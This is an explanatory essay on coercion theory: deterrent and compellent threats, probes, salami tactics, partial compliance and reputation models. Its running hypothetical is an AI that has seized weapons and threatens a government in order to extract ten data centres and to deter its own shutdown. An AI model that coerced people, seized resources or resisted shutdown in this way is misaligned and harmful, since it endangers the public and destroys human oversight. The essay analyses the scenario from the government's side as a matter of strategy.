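# Testing a coercer's resolve through limited defiance and partial compliance

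## Threats, resolve and the kinds of limited defiance

Limited defiance is a response to a threat in which the threatened party disobeys a little, rather than giving in or refusing outright, and watches how the other side reacts. The party usually disobeys in a way it can take back. Most of the theory comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that certain acts would mean war, and each had to guess whether the other meant it. The economist Thomas Schelling described how threats work and how people get around them in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. George and Smoke (1974), in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, classified the ways states had defied American threats since 1948.

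Limited defiance is attractive because it can help a government learn whether a threat is empty. A government that complies in full never finds out, while one that refuses outright does, but may suffer everything that was threatened.

The coercer is the party that makes a threat, and the target is the party that has to decide how to answer it. Neither word implies who is in the right. When the United States warned that a Soviet attack on West Berlin would mean war, the United States was the coercer and the Soviet Union was the target. This holds even if the Soviet Union is seen as the aggressor, because its leaders were under threat and needed to find out whether the United States would carry it out. George and Smoke use different terms, calling the party that makes the threat the "defender" and the party that challenges it the "initiator".

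They had to find out American resolve, meaning the coercer's willingness to carry out the threat if the target defies it. Resolve is distinct from ability, which is the capacity to carry out the threat, and from credibility, which is the target's belief that the coercer would do so. Schelling illustrates the difference with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a man who makes explosives for anarchists in London. The police know who he is but leave him alone because he carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the ball that would set it off. When a younger man asks why anybody should believe he would blow himself up, he answers that the explosives protect him only because the police think he would use them. The nitroglycerin is his ability, his readiness to squeeze the ball is his resolve, and the officers' belief in that readiness is his credibility.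 Since the police never try to seize him, he would be just as safe if he were bluffing.

A coercer's resolve can change after it makes a threat. Schelling writes that governments have bluffed, and have also made threats they meant but then decided not to carry out. So resolve has to mean what the coercer would do when defied, whatever it intended when it made the threat. A coercer can try to avoid this later decision by making the threat take effect automatically, in which case the target has no resolve left to test. Resolve can also vary from one demand to the next. *Deterrence Theory Revisited* (Jervis, 1979), a review of George and Smoke's book, reported that newer research put more emphasis on how much each side cares about the issue itself, and that earlier theorists had exaggerated the importance of declared commitments. If that is right, a coercer may be ready to fight over one issue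 but not another, even if it has the same weapons in both cases.

A coercer makes a deterrent threat to stop the target from doing something, and a compellent threat to get the target to do something, often by a deadline. Schelling coined "compellence" because English had no settled word for threats that demand action. Jervis notes that "deterrence theory" has become the common name for a theory that covers both kinds of threat.

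### An AI that demands ten data centres

Suppose an AI system has gained control of a stock of weapons. It orders a government to hand over ten of the data centres that such systems run on, one every three days. It also orders the government not to shut it down. It says it will use the weapons if the government disobeys either order.

The AI's order to hand over the data centres is a compellent threat with the three parts that George and Smoke list for the classical ultimatum: a demand, a time limit and a penalty for noncompliance. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, a survey of George's work, lists three looser forms. In a "tacit ultimatum", the coercer leaves one of those parts unspoken. A "try-and-see" approach has no explicit threat or time limit, and in a "gradual turning of the screw" the coercer raises the pressure by degrees. The AI's order allows none of this flexibility.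 Its order not to shut it down is a deterrent threat, which has no deadline and which the government obeys by leaving the AI running.

The AI backs both orders with the same weapons, but it may not be equally ready to use them for both. Schelling recalls a scene from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs, because a dead man can't tell them, and the prisoner knows it. An AI that attacks a country for handing over a data centre late may likewise destroy the building or power lines it needs, or kill the staff. But if the government is about to switch it off, an AI that cares about staying on may have nothing to gain by holding back. A government could therefore reasonably doubt the threat meant to compel the handover more than the one meant to deter a shutdown, and testing the handover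 schedule would tell it little about how the AI would respond to an attempt to switch it off.

Schelling argues that a huge punishment suits a deterrent threat because, if the threat works, the punishment never happens. Threatening a huge punishment to make someone act works less well, since he has no reason to believe the threat until it is carried out, and by then the damage is done. This argument weakens if the coercer can divide the punishment into smaller parts. The coercer can then use what George, in Levy's account, called "exemplary" force, which is just enough violence to show that more will follow. An AI could do this with a hundred small weapons but not with a single enormous one.

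The government also doesn't know whether the AI can fire the weapons (it may hold the codes without controlling the launchers) or whether it would. Engineers might settle part of the doubt about ability without defying the AI. The doubt about resolve is harder to settle that way, so a government might consider a small act of disobedience. But if the AI does nothing in response, the government can't tell whether it is unwilling or unable. The difference matters because an AI that is merely unable today could become able later, perhaps with the help of the data centres it has collected in the meantime.

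### Three ways to challenge a deterrent threat

George and Smoke studied eleven cases between 1948 and 1962, from the Berlin blockade to the Cuban missile crisis, in which American deterrence failed wholly or in part. They found three patterns. Levy summarises them, and what separates them is what the challenger believed about the coercer's commitment, that is, about how firmly the coercer had bound itself to respond. (The challenger is simply a target that defies a deterrent threat.)

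A challenger who thinks the commitment is weak tries a fait accompli, taking the disputed thing at once and leaving the coercer to accept the loss or fight to undo it. Levy's example is Hitler's move into the Rhineland. The political scientist Oran Young, quoted in a War on the Rocks essay, called the tactic "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate" or else stand down. It is also common. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand without provoking a major war, cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat.

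If the challenger finds the commitment ambiguous, it can try a limited probe, creating a small crisis that it can call off, to make the coercer clarify what it will and won't defend. Levy's examples are China's conduct in the Taiwan Strait in 1954 and 1955 and the Soviet construction of the Berlin Wall in 1961. The Wall doesn't quite fit the description of a reversible probe, since it stood for 28 years, but it does show that a probe can become lasting if it meets no resistance.

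A challenger uses controlled pressure when it believes that the coercer's commitment is real but expects the coercer to be badly placed to act on it. The challenger works on that weakness until the coercer decides that its options are too few and its risks too great. The Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948 is the standard case. Schelling describes a less familiar one from June 1945. French troops under de Gaulle had occupied part of northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they gave way. Schelling doesn't use George and Smoke's term "controlled pressure" for this case, but it fits, because the French threat applied to an attack and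 Truman never did anything that looked like one.

George and Smoke also argued that, with very few exceptions, a state challenges a deterrent threat only once it believes it can calculate the risks of its chosen move and control the unacceptable ones. The source of that confidence differs by pattern. A state that probes thinks it can stop, while one that applies controlled pressure thinks the coercer would have to shoot first. A state that attempts a fait accompli can control very little after the act, so it depends almost entirely on being right that the coercer won't respond.

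George and Smoke also distinguished risks that a challenger calculates to be high from risks it can't calculate, and suggested that threats deter better when the risk is incalculable. Levy finds this plausible and cites economics experiments in which people prefer to bet on known odds. The government in the data-centre example faces an incalculable risk, because governments have dealt with each other for centuries but never with an armed AI. On George and Smoke's account, it would most likely not test the AI. But Levy also raises the possibility that a strongly motivated actor may adjust its estimate of the risk to suit what it already wants to do. A government desperate to keep its data centres could talk itself into unfounded confidence.

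The eleven cases behind this typology are all failures of deterrence. Levy thinks this does little harm when the aim is only to list the ways deterrence fails, and that seems right. A more serious weakness is that the definitions depend on what the challengers believed, and the challengers were mostly communist governments whose documents George and Smoke couldn't read. They conceded that their evidence was incomplete for this reason. One often has to infer the belief from the act, so a move counts as a probe because it was small and reversible.

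The patterns also overlap. George and Smoke concluded that deterrence failed in stages in nearly all their cases. At each stage, the coercer got some warning and the challenger got some feedback it could use in its next move. The challenger could also "design around" the threat, in their phrase, by finding a way to hurt the coercer's interests that the threat didn't cover. The more exactly a coercer defines its red line, the act that will trigger punishment, the more clearly the target can see which acts fall just short of it.

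### Salami tactics and partial compliance

Salami tactics exploit the same gap repeatedly. The name goes back at least to the late 1940s and the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted of cutting off his rivals like slices of salami. Schelling thought a child must have invented the method. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

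Every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. Schelling observes that no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray across its border. A target can therefore test a commitment with small violations that it can disown, such as stopping a convoy or flying over a frontier. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident or blames a subordinate. If it meets none, it continues and does a little more. *Credible Commitments* describes an imaginary Soviet takeover of West Berlin through a series of small steps, each with its own explanation, and asks whether each one is an invasion.

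*Salami Tactics* analyses the coercer's side of this with a formal model. After each slice the coercer can let it go or retaliate. It lets the slice go when retaliating would cost more than the present and future influence it expects to save. As a simplified inequality, the coercer lets the slice pass when

c > p × (v + f)

where c is the cost of retaliating, p the chance that retaliation restores what was lost, v the value of the slice and f the further losses the coercer expects if it does nothing.

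Suppose that each of the ten data centres is worth 1 to the AI, that it would lose 5 by using the weapons, and that using them would certainly bring the government back into line, so that p is 1. If the government withholds one data centre and the AI expects to lose no more, it stands to lose 1 and does not respond. If it takes the first missing data centre as a sign that the other nine will follow, it stands to lose 10 and uses the weapons. The slice is the same size in both cases, and only f, the AI's guess about what comes next, is different. This is why *Salami Tactics* advises a state that uses the method to look modest and claim limited aims, and warns that frequent and brazen slices make the rival fear a larger plan. Schelling thinks the Soviets made roughly this mistake in Cuba, where they kept going further without seeing that the United States would tolerate only so much.

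The same act can be both a slice and a probe. The *War on the Rocks* essay calls North Korea's history of small attacks a gradual fait accompli and, in the same passage, a recurring deliberate probe. Slices and probes differ in purpose. A state cuts slices to gain something and learns about the coercer along the way. *Salami Tactics* notes that even a failed slice can provide useful intelligence. But a state that probes may be glad to give back whatever it took, provided it learned what it wanted to know.

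Partial compliance means meeting some of a demand, or meeting it late, while withholding the rest. It is close to the reverse of salami tactics, in which the target of a deterrent threat starts from full obedience and disobeys a little at a time. The target of a compellent threat starts from disobedience and complies a little at a time. Compellent demands make this easy because, as Schelling points out, they tend to convey only a general direction. "Go back" doesn't specify how far, and "cooperate" has no obvious end. Even the AI's demand, which looks exact, is ambiguous in this way. A data centre consists of a building, several thousand machines, a power supply, a staff and many passwords, and a government could hand over some of these and claim to have met the demand.

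Partial compliance is not always a test of the coercer's resolve. A government may deliver late because it can't deliver sooner, and this can look like defiance to outsiders.

| Form | Size | Reversibility | Openness | What the target hopes to learn | In the data-centre example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fait accompli | Large: the whole disputed thing at once | Low, by design | Often secret beforehand, obvious afterwards | Very little in advance; only whether the coercer accepts the loss | The government shuts the AI down without warning, or destroys the machines in all ten data centres |
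| Limited probe | Small | High: the target can stop at once | Open enough for the coercer to notice | Whether the threat covers this act, and how the coercer responds | The government hands over the first data centre six hours late and says so |
| Controlled pressure | Small on any one day, large over weeks | High at first, lower as the damage builds up | Open | Whether a coercer that means its threat can find a moment to act on it | The government leaves the AI running but supplies a little less electricity and fewer spare parts each week |
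| Salami tactics | Each step tiny, the sum large | High for a single step, low for the sum | Often disguised as accident or routine | Where the coercer's threshold lies | Each data centre arrives a few hours later than the one before, with a few more machines missing |
| Partial compliance | Anything from a trifling shortfall to most of the demand | High: the target can still deliver the rest | Open or hidden | How much of the demand the coercer insists on | The government hands over the buildings and keeps the passwords, or delivers three and asks to talk |

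Some of the examples in the last column are alarming. The AI decides what counts as a shutdown, and nobody can be sure in advance that it won't count a 10% cut to its electricity as one, even though that isn't a shutdown in ordinary English.

### When doing nothing is already defiance

George and Smoke's challengers were all answering deterrent threats, which a state can comply with by doing nothing. The Soviet Union, for example, could have left West Berlin alone for a year without defying anyone. But doing nothing can defy a compellent threat, as when a government refuses an AI's demand completely by leaving its data centres alone for three days. The typology therefore needs some changes before it applies to compellent threats.

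Limited defiance requires giving up more under a compellent threat than under a deterrent one. A government can test a deterrent threat with a small forbidden act, but to defy a compellent threat only slightly, it must do most of what the AI demands. If it hands over the first data centre six hours late, it learns something about the AI's patience but loses the data centre.

The government also loses control over timing. A state that probes a deterrent threat chooses when to do so, and if the reaction frightens it, it can wait for months before trying again. Schelling writes that a compellent threat needs a deadline, "otherwise tomorrow never comes". The deadline must allow enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. The AI has chosen three days, in which the government must plan a test, run it, work out what the AI's response means and decide what to do about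 the next building. It has to do this ten times in a month. Some deadlines are less firm than they sound. The Soviet note on Berlin of November 1958 allowed six months, and George and Smoke point out that its wording left unclear whether talks had to finish by then or merely start.

Backing out is harder too. The child who hears a shout can take his feet out of the water and be back where he started. To back out, a government whose late delivery provokes a furious response has to deliver, in public and under pressure. Schelling stresses how conspicuous this kind of compliance is. A state that refrains from something can always say that it never meant to do it, but a government that hands over a data centre can't plausibly claim that the timing was a coincidence. Levy notes that people accept larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that this helps to explain why compellent threats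 succeed less easily than deterrent ones. Because the data centres already belong to the government, its leaders may resist more stubbornly than the AI expects, and may also run tests that they would have thought reckless if they were only hoping to gain something.

When the deadline passes and nothing has happened, the coercer has to make the next move, which favours the target. In Schelling's example, one driver has parked across the road and another threatens to ram him unless he moves. The decision to collide still lies with the driver who made the threat. Similarly, the AI has to start the violence, over a building it doesn't yet have. Doing nothing therefore defies the demand completely, yet it is physically about the least provocative thing the government can do. Under the deterrent half of the AI's threat, by contrast, the government would have to act first by reaching for the switch,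 and the AI would only have to respond.

The AI's choice to make its demands in instalments complicates this, because a coercer can also proceed in small steps. Schelling describes low-level intrusion as a way to start a compellent action gradually, like a driver who creeps forward and nudges the other car's fender instead of charging at it. Few governments would risk a war over one data centre, but many might over ten. By asking for one at a time, the AI keeps each demand below the point at which the government would fight, but it also gives the government ten chances to comply late.

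Refusing the first data centre also won't show the government whether the AI will later demand an eleventh. Schelling argues that any threat comes with a promise not to hurt the target if it complies. For a compellent threat, the coercer must also promise not to come back and ask for more. Partial compliance is a little more informative than defiance, because a government that delivers one data centre on time and holds back the next sees how the AI behaves after both obedience and disobedience.

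The boundary between the two kinds of threat is not perfectly sharp. Schelling says that a threat meant to stop something already under way is much like a compellent threat, because the target must change its behaviour and somebody has to set a deadline. Wording is a poor guide to which kind a threat is. If the AI rephrased its demand as a prohibition ("do not be in possession of that building on Thursday"), the government would still have to act to obey it.

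### Two hard cases

Suppose the government is due to hand over the first data centre at noon on the third day. At ten that morning, it tells the AI that a transformer has failed and the handover will be a day late.

If the transformer really failed, this isn't a probe, because nobody chose it to learn anything. The government may still learn something, just as a motorist learns about the police by speeding without noticing. If the government invented the failure, it is a probe of the sort Schelling describes, with a retreat prepared in advance. The excuse makes the test safer because the AI can overlook the delay without seeming weak, and the government can deliver the next day without seeming submissive. But it also makes the result much less informative. If the AI waits, it may be bluffing, or it may have believed the story about the transformer, so its patience is weak evidence that it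 would tolerate disobedience. A government that wants to learn more has to make the excuse less believable each time, which makes the test less safe. If the AI can inspect the transformer, the excuse may offer no safety.

In the other case, the government hands over the building on time after removing forty of its nine thousand machines. The AI doesn't count the machines, and nothing happens over the next week.

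This is defiance, since the AI demanded the whole data centre, and it is also hidden partial compliance. It doesn't test the AI's resolve, meaning its willingness to respond to defiance, because the AI doesn't know that any has occurred. At most it tests how well the AI keeps watch. But the government can't tell whether the AI hasn't noticed or has noticed and decided to let it go. Officials who take the silence for weakness may remove four hundred machines from the next building, or four thousand, and cross the AI's threshold while believing that they have already measured it. They would need some sign that the AI had counted the machines, such as a query about the inventory, before they could read anything into its silence.

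## What the coercer's reaction reveals

Suppose the AI did count the machines, saw that forty were missing and did nothing. The government can conclude from this that the AI is bluffing only if a bluffing AI is more likely to ignore the shortfall than one that means its threat. If both would have ignored it, the government can't tell from the quiet week which one it faces.

Models of this problem usually sort coercers into two types. A resolute type would carry out its threat if the target refused outright. A bluffer would not, either because it is unwilling or because it is unable. The coercer knows its own type, but the target has only an estimate. After a probe, it can revise that estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

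chance that the coercer is resolute = p × R / (p × R + (1 − p) × B)

where p is the target's estimate before the probe, R is the probability that a resolute type would react as the coercer did, and B is the probability that a bluffer would.

If R and B are equal, the target's estimate does not change. Targets can easily overlook B. A resolute coercer is likely to reply angrily, but a bluffer also has good reasons to sound angry. If resolute coercers reply angrily nine times in ten and bluffers eight times in ten, an angry reply raises the estimated probability of resolve only from 50% to 53%. Game theorists say that the two types "pool" when they react alike and "separate" when they react differently, though many cases fall in between.

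### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The government thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the AI is resolute. On a single scale of harm, complying rates 30, full execution of the threat rates 100, and a mild punishment, such as the loss of a power line, rates 5. If the government refuses outright, a resolute AI carries out its threat and a bluffer does nothing, so the expected harm (each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up) is 0.4 × 100 = 40. The harm from complying is 30 whichever type the AI is. Without a test, the government therefore does better to comply, and it should refuse only if the chance that the AI is resolute is below 0.3.

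In this case, the government tries a small act of defiance first. The second and third columns of the table give the assumed probability of each reaction from each type of coercer, and the other figures are calculated from these.

| The AI's reaction | If resolute | If bluffing | Overall chance | Chance the AI is resolute, given this reaction | Better course now | Expected loss, including the test |
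|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the threat in full | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | None left | 100 |
| Punishes mildly | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.71 | Comply | 35 |
| Lets it pass | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.14 | Refuse | 14.3 |

The probability that the AI is resolute and punishes mildly is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the probability that it is bluffing and punishes mildly is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. The total probability of a mild punishment is therefore 0.42, and if the government sees one, the chance that the AI is resolute is 0.30 / 0.42, or 71%. The government would now lose 71 on average by refusing, so it complies, losing 30 on top of the 5 it has already lost. If the AI lets the defiance pass, the chance that it is resolute drops to 14%, and refusing becomes the better choice.

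The expected loss from testing and then choosing the better course is

0.02 × 100 + 0.42 × 35 + 0.56 × 14.3 = 24.7

which beats complying by 5.3. If the government could simply know the AI's type, it would comply with a resolute AI and refuse a bluffer, and its expected loss would be 0.4 × 30 = 12. So the test captures less than a third of what perfect knowledge would be worth.

Following the table also carries a serious risk that the average doesn't show. The government suffers the full threat 10% of the time, 2% during the test and 8% afterwards, when a resolute AI that let the small defiance pass then punishes the refusal. Complying avoids this risk, provided the AI keeps its side of the bargain. A cautious government might therefore prefer to comply, unless the figure of 100 already reflects how much it fears the threat being carried out.

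Testing helps only when the government is fairly unsure whether the coercer is resolved. With the same losses and reactions, it is the best of the three courses if the government initially puts the chance that the coercer is resolved between about 0.13 and 0.52. Below that range, the government should refuse without testing. Above it, the coercer would probably punish the test and the government would then comply anyway.

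### When the test stops paying

Suppose a bluffer imitates a resolute AI more closely, punishing the small defiance mildly with probability 0.80 instead of 0.20, and everything else is unchanged. Each type now lets the defiance pass with probability 0.20, so if the AI does nothing, the chance that it is resolute stays at 0.4. A mild punishment lowers that chance slightly, to 0.38, because bluffers now punish mildly a little more often than resolute AIs do. Both figures are above 0.3, so the government complies whatever it sees, unless the AI has already carried out its threat. The test therefore cannot change the government's decision, and its expected loss is 35.3, compared with 30 for complying at once.

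Suppose the bluffer behaves as in the original example, but execution causes a loss of 1,000. The AI's reactions are as informative as before, and the chance that it is resolute still falls to 0.14 when it does nothing. But the government should now refuse only if that chance is below 0.03. For inaction to lower it that far, bluffers would have to let the defiance pass about 22 times as often as resolute AIs, and here they do so only four times as often. No result would justify refusal, so testing causes a loss of 51.5 without changing the government's decision.

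A more informative test wouldn't make testing worthwhile for the government here. The 2% chance that the test triggers the threat adds 20 to the government's expected loss. Even if the test immediately revealed the AI's type with certainty, the government would still have to comply with a resolute AI, which adds another 11.4. The total of 31.4, before counting any mild punishments, already exceeds the loss of 30 from complying without a test. For a very destructive threat, the chance that the test provokes the full response matters more than how much the test reveals.

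The same chance can make a test not worth running at the original stakes. Suppose a resolute AI still lets a small defiance pass with probability 0.20, but carries out the full threat more often and imposes a mild punishment less often. If x is the probability that it carries out the full threat, the expected loss from testing is 23.4 + 26x, which exceeds 30 once x is above about 0.25. A government therefore needs a reasonably good idea of how a resolute coercer treats minor disobedience, and it can't get that from the threat, which usually covers only full disobedience.

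All these calculations treat the AI's reactions as fixed, like the error rates of a medical test. But a coercer may know that the target is testing it and choose its reaction to influence what the target concludes.

### Why a bluffer may punish early

Economists first studied this problem in price wars. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain store that faces one possible competitor in each of several towns. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop. When one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which costs both of them money. In the terms used here, the chain is the coercer, opening a shop is defiance, and starting a price war is carrying out the threat.

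Selten showed that if all players were fully informed and fully rational, the chain would not fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest, although intuition suggests that it should. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it shares the market, and the competitor, knowing this, opens a shop. In the second-last town, a price war would be pointless, because the competitor in the last town will open a shop whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out that even after a long series of price wars, the next competitor would still be confident that the chain will give in. Selten found it disturbing that the theory disagreed with plausible behaviour, and thought that explaining what people do would need a theory of limited rationality.

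If Selten's argument held in practice, a government could safely defy any coercer that would rather not carry out its threat. Two papers published together in 1982 showed that a small change in the argument's assumptions can defeat it. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) kept the players rational but made the competitors slightly unsure whether the chain dislikes price wars. They call a chain "strong" if it prefers fighting to sharing and "weak" if it prefers sharing. These correspond to the resolute type and the bluffer.

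In Kreps and Wilson's model, a bluffer gets a payoff of *a* (where *a* > 1) each time a target obeys, 0 if it lets a defiance pass and −1 if it punishes. A target gets 0 for obeying, *b* for defying without punishment (where 0 < *b* < 1) and *b* − 1 for defying and being punished. A target therefore defies when it thinks the chance of punishment is below *b*. Kreps and Wilson found that, with *n* demands still to come, the target obeys if the chance that the coercer is resolute is greater than *b*ⁿ.

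That threshold shrinks quickly as the number of remaining demands grows. If b is one half and ten demands remain, it is 1 in 1,024, so even a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the coercer is resolute makes the target obey. The suspicion works because a bluffer who lets one defiance pass reveals that it is bluffing, and every later target defies it too. Punishing lowers the bluffer's payoff by 1 now but protects everything it hopes to collect later.

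Kreps and Wilson trace a case in which b is one half and the initial chance of a resolute coercer is one in ten. With ten demands, like the AI's ten data centres, the target would obey the first seven without testing. If it did defy one of these, both types would be certain to punish it, so R and B in Bayes' rule would both be 1 and the chance of resolve would stay at 10%. The target defies at the eighth demand, when a bluffer has fewer demands left and punishes only one time in three. A punishment at that point raises the chance of resolve from 10% to 25%. If the target defies again at the ninth demand and the coercer punishes again, the chance rises to 50%. At the tenth demand, a bluffer gives in.

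A government would thus learn most from a probe near the end of the series of demands, when it has already handed over most of what it wanted to keep. It would also need to know when the end is near, and it can't be sure that the AI will stop at ten demands. Milgrom and Roberts show that when the demands have no known end, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own) in which the threat to punish is credible. There are also many other equilibria, so the theory gives the government less guidance.

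Milgrom and Roberts introduced doubt differently. In the game they treat as by far the most likely, the coercer always finds punishment costly, but the targets allow a small chance that it follows a simple rule, either to always punish or to never punish. The effect on early challenges is much the same. They also found that as this doubt shrinks towards zero, the chance that punishment would deter a target stays well above zero, while the chance that punishment occurs falls to zero. A coercer could therefore have no record of punishing anyone because nobody has dared to defy it, and a government that took this as a sign of bluffing would be wrong.

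Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that a bluffer may keep punishing even when every target knows it is weak, as long as the targets aren't sure that the others know. If a government secretly obtained proof that the AI was bluffing, the AI might still punish that government, because the AI wouldn't know that its bluff had failed.

If the coercer is also unsure about the target, the result resembles a game of chicken. A defiant government may want a reputation for stubbornness as much as the AI wants one for ruthlessness, and then each side keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first. In a continuous-time version of the model, Kreps and Wilson calculate how often the target must give in for a bluffing coercer to be just willing to continue. The coercer loses 1 per unit of time while it holds out and gains a × t if the target gives in with t units left, so the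 target must give in at a rate of 1 / (a × t). If a is 2 and five units remain, that is a one-in-ten chance per unit of time. Each side usually sees the other hold out for another round, and a probe that was supposed to be brief can become a contest in which two bluffers do each other a lot of damage.

These results depend on some convenient assumptions. Punishment in the model is small enough to repeat, which fits an AI that cuts power lines better than one whose only weapon would destroy a city. Kreps and Wilson also admit that they made reputation unusually fragile, since a single act of leniency destroys it, and that this makes it more valuable to protect. More seriously, they suspect that a modeler can get almost any result from such a game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and that game theory can't help with that choice. This matters for a government facing an armed AI, because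 the government would have to decide which kinds of AI it might be dealing with before it could interpret anything the AI did.

### Why a resolute coercer may let a small defiance pass

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a resolute coercer always punishes, so leniency proves that a coercer is bluffing. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes conditions under which leniency does not prove whether a coercer is bluffing. In its model, a challenger can launch a small "probative" attack and follow it with a larger "primary" one. Levine and Ohanian call the defender, here the coercer, strong if punishing is a small burden for it and weak if the burden is larger.

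The coercer begins by announcing how it will punish each attack. Each side then privately learns which of two types it is. The coercer can secretly abandon its announced policy, but doing so hurts it, perhaps politically. A normal challenger weighs gains against losses. A committed challenger makes the small attack regardless, then tries to stop, and sometimes can't. Levine and Ohanian interpret committed challengers who stop as "sincere", meaning they wanted only what they took first, and those who continue as "hard".

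They assume that the small attack is worth so little by itself that no normal challenger makes it firmly intending to stop there. They also let the coercer pick the equilibrium that suits it best.

A coercer with no need to prove its strength does best to wait for the larger attack, because it avoids the burden of punishing challengers who would have stopped anyway. Suppose that one challenger in five is committed and that 30% of committed challengers continue to the larger attack. If the threat keeps normal challengers away, a coercer that punishes every small attack must punish 20% of the time, compared with 6% if it punishes only the larger attack.

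In the pooling equilibrium, both types of coercer leave the small attack unpunished. Normal challengers don't attack, since they expect to suffer if they go on to the larger attack. In the separating equilibrium, a strong coercer punishes the small attack to prove its strength, while a weak one abandons its policy and does nothing. Normal challengers always make the small attack, then try to withdraw if the coercer punishes them and continue if it doesn't.

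Pooling is likelier when it is expensive for the coercer to abandon its announced policy. Levine and Ohanian give a sufficient condition:

R > w × q × s × (a + 1) / (1 − s)

In this formula, R is the loss from abandoning the policy, not the probability in Bayes' rule, and w is a weak coercer's loss per unit of punishment. q is the chance that the challenger is committed, and s is the chance that an attempt to stop fails. The normal challenger gains a from the small attack, and its gain from the larger attack is set at 1. The larger attack must also do enough harm to be worth deterring. If it would do little harm, the coercer does best to punish neither attack.

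Separating is more likely when punishing does little harm to a strong coercer and a lot to a weak one. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of the coercer's prior reputation. Its theorem requires a low initial chance that the coercer is strong, but according to the explanation after the theorem, a high chance makes separating more likely. The theorem fits better with the claim in the introduction that a coercer already known to be strong has no need to prove it.

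Suppose that, in the worked example, a resolute AI is patient and lets the small defiance pass with probability 0.80, just as a bluffer does, punishes it mildly with probability 0.15 and carries out the threat in full with probability 0.05. If the government knows this, it will comply even when the AI does nothing, and its expected loss from testing is 32.3. If it wrongly keeps the original figures and the AI does nothing, it will think the chance of resolve has fallen to 14% when it is still 40%, and it will refuse. Its expected loss from testing is then 40.3, slightly more than if it had refused outright without a test.

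Kreps and Wilson found an equilibrium in which both types of coercer let the first defiance pass. They dismissed it because it holds only if the target would take punishment as a sign of weakness, a belief they thought was not very sensible. Levine and Ohanian offer a better reason for leniency: the coercer doesn't yet know whether the target will go further.

Levine and Ohanian's historical cases are less convincing. They count Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 as a small attack by a sincere challenger, since Turkey attacked neither Greece nor the Greek part of the island in the following 49 years. They see Hitler as a hard challenger, and think Chamberlain let the small attack on Czechoslovakia pass but was committed to punishing the larger one on Poland. In Kosovo, they think Serbia probed for weakness and NATO answered by bombing. In each case they infer the challenger's type from what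 it did next. The cases show that the model can describe very different outcomes, but they don't test it, because nobody could have used the model in 1938 to tell which kind of challenger Hitler was.

Which model fits better depends on the coercer. Kreps and Wilson's seems the better guide when a coercer expects many similar acts of defiance and can punish each one with little loss to itself, as an AI that takes data centres one at a time might. Levine and Ohanian's fits a coercer that cares mainly about one large act, such as a shutdown, and can safely wait to see whether small acts are leading up to it. The same AI could be in both positions at once, punishing a late delivery severely but ignoring a small cut in its electricity.

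### Reputation games in the laboratory

Both models assume that players calculate very well. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested the reputation argument with a lending game, which involves trust rather than threats but has the same structure. In each of eight consecutive rounds, a lender decides whether to lend and a borrower decides whether to repay. The payoffs were set so that most borrowers would rather keep the money, while a few would rather repay. In theory, even a dishonest borrower should repay at first, to look honest, and then default more and more often towards the end.

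After many repetitions, people played roughly this way, although borrowers repaid more often and for longer than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the excess by assuming that lenders privately added a 17% chance that a borrower would want to repay, on top of the chance the experimenters had set. This is plausible, since people bring beliefs about honesty into a laboratory. But Camerer and Weigelt chose the figure to fit the results, so the fit is weak support for the theory.

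An experiment at Princeton University comes closer to coercion. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had each defender face a series of four or eight challengers. Challengers knew that a third of the defenders were "committed", with payoffs that made fighting the better choice, and they could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers. The other defenders earned 300 points if a challenger stayed out, 160 if they backed down when challenged and 70 if they fought. The subjects played the series four times for real money.

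The vast majority of first challengers entered, and many uncommitted defenders backed down. The theory predicts instead that an uncommitted defender facing eight challengers will always fight the first three, and that those three will therefore stay out. After four repetitions, about half of the uncommitted defenders with eight challengers still gave in to the first one. Defenders with eight challengers were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than defenders with four, although they had more to gain from a tough reputation.

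Early challenges were therefore more informative than the theory predicts. If every uncommitted defender had fought the first challenger, a fight would have left the chance of facing a committed defender at one third. Only half of them fought, so a fight raised that chance to one half, assuming that committed defenders always fought. A defender who backed down was almost certainly uncommitted. Tingley and Walter suggest that some early challengers may have entered partly to provide this information to later challengers, though they also mention a simpler motive, which is that some challengers thought the payoffs were unfair.

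Later, the defenders erred in the opposite direction. Uncommitted defenders who hadn't yet backed down kept fighting until the second-to-last challenger, long after fighting had stopped being worthwhile. They may have been slow to notice the mistake because it did them little harm.

A reputation for fighting did help defenders, however. Challengers were more likely to enter against a defender who had backed down before, and uncommitted defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that round but more in later ones. The subjects did not simply enjoy fighting. When Tingley and Walter ran a one-round version with new subjects, uncommitted defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, far less often than when others were going to hear about it.

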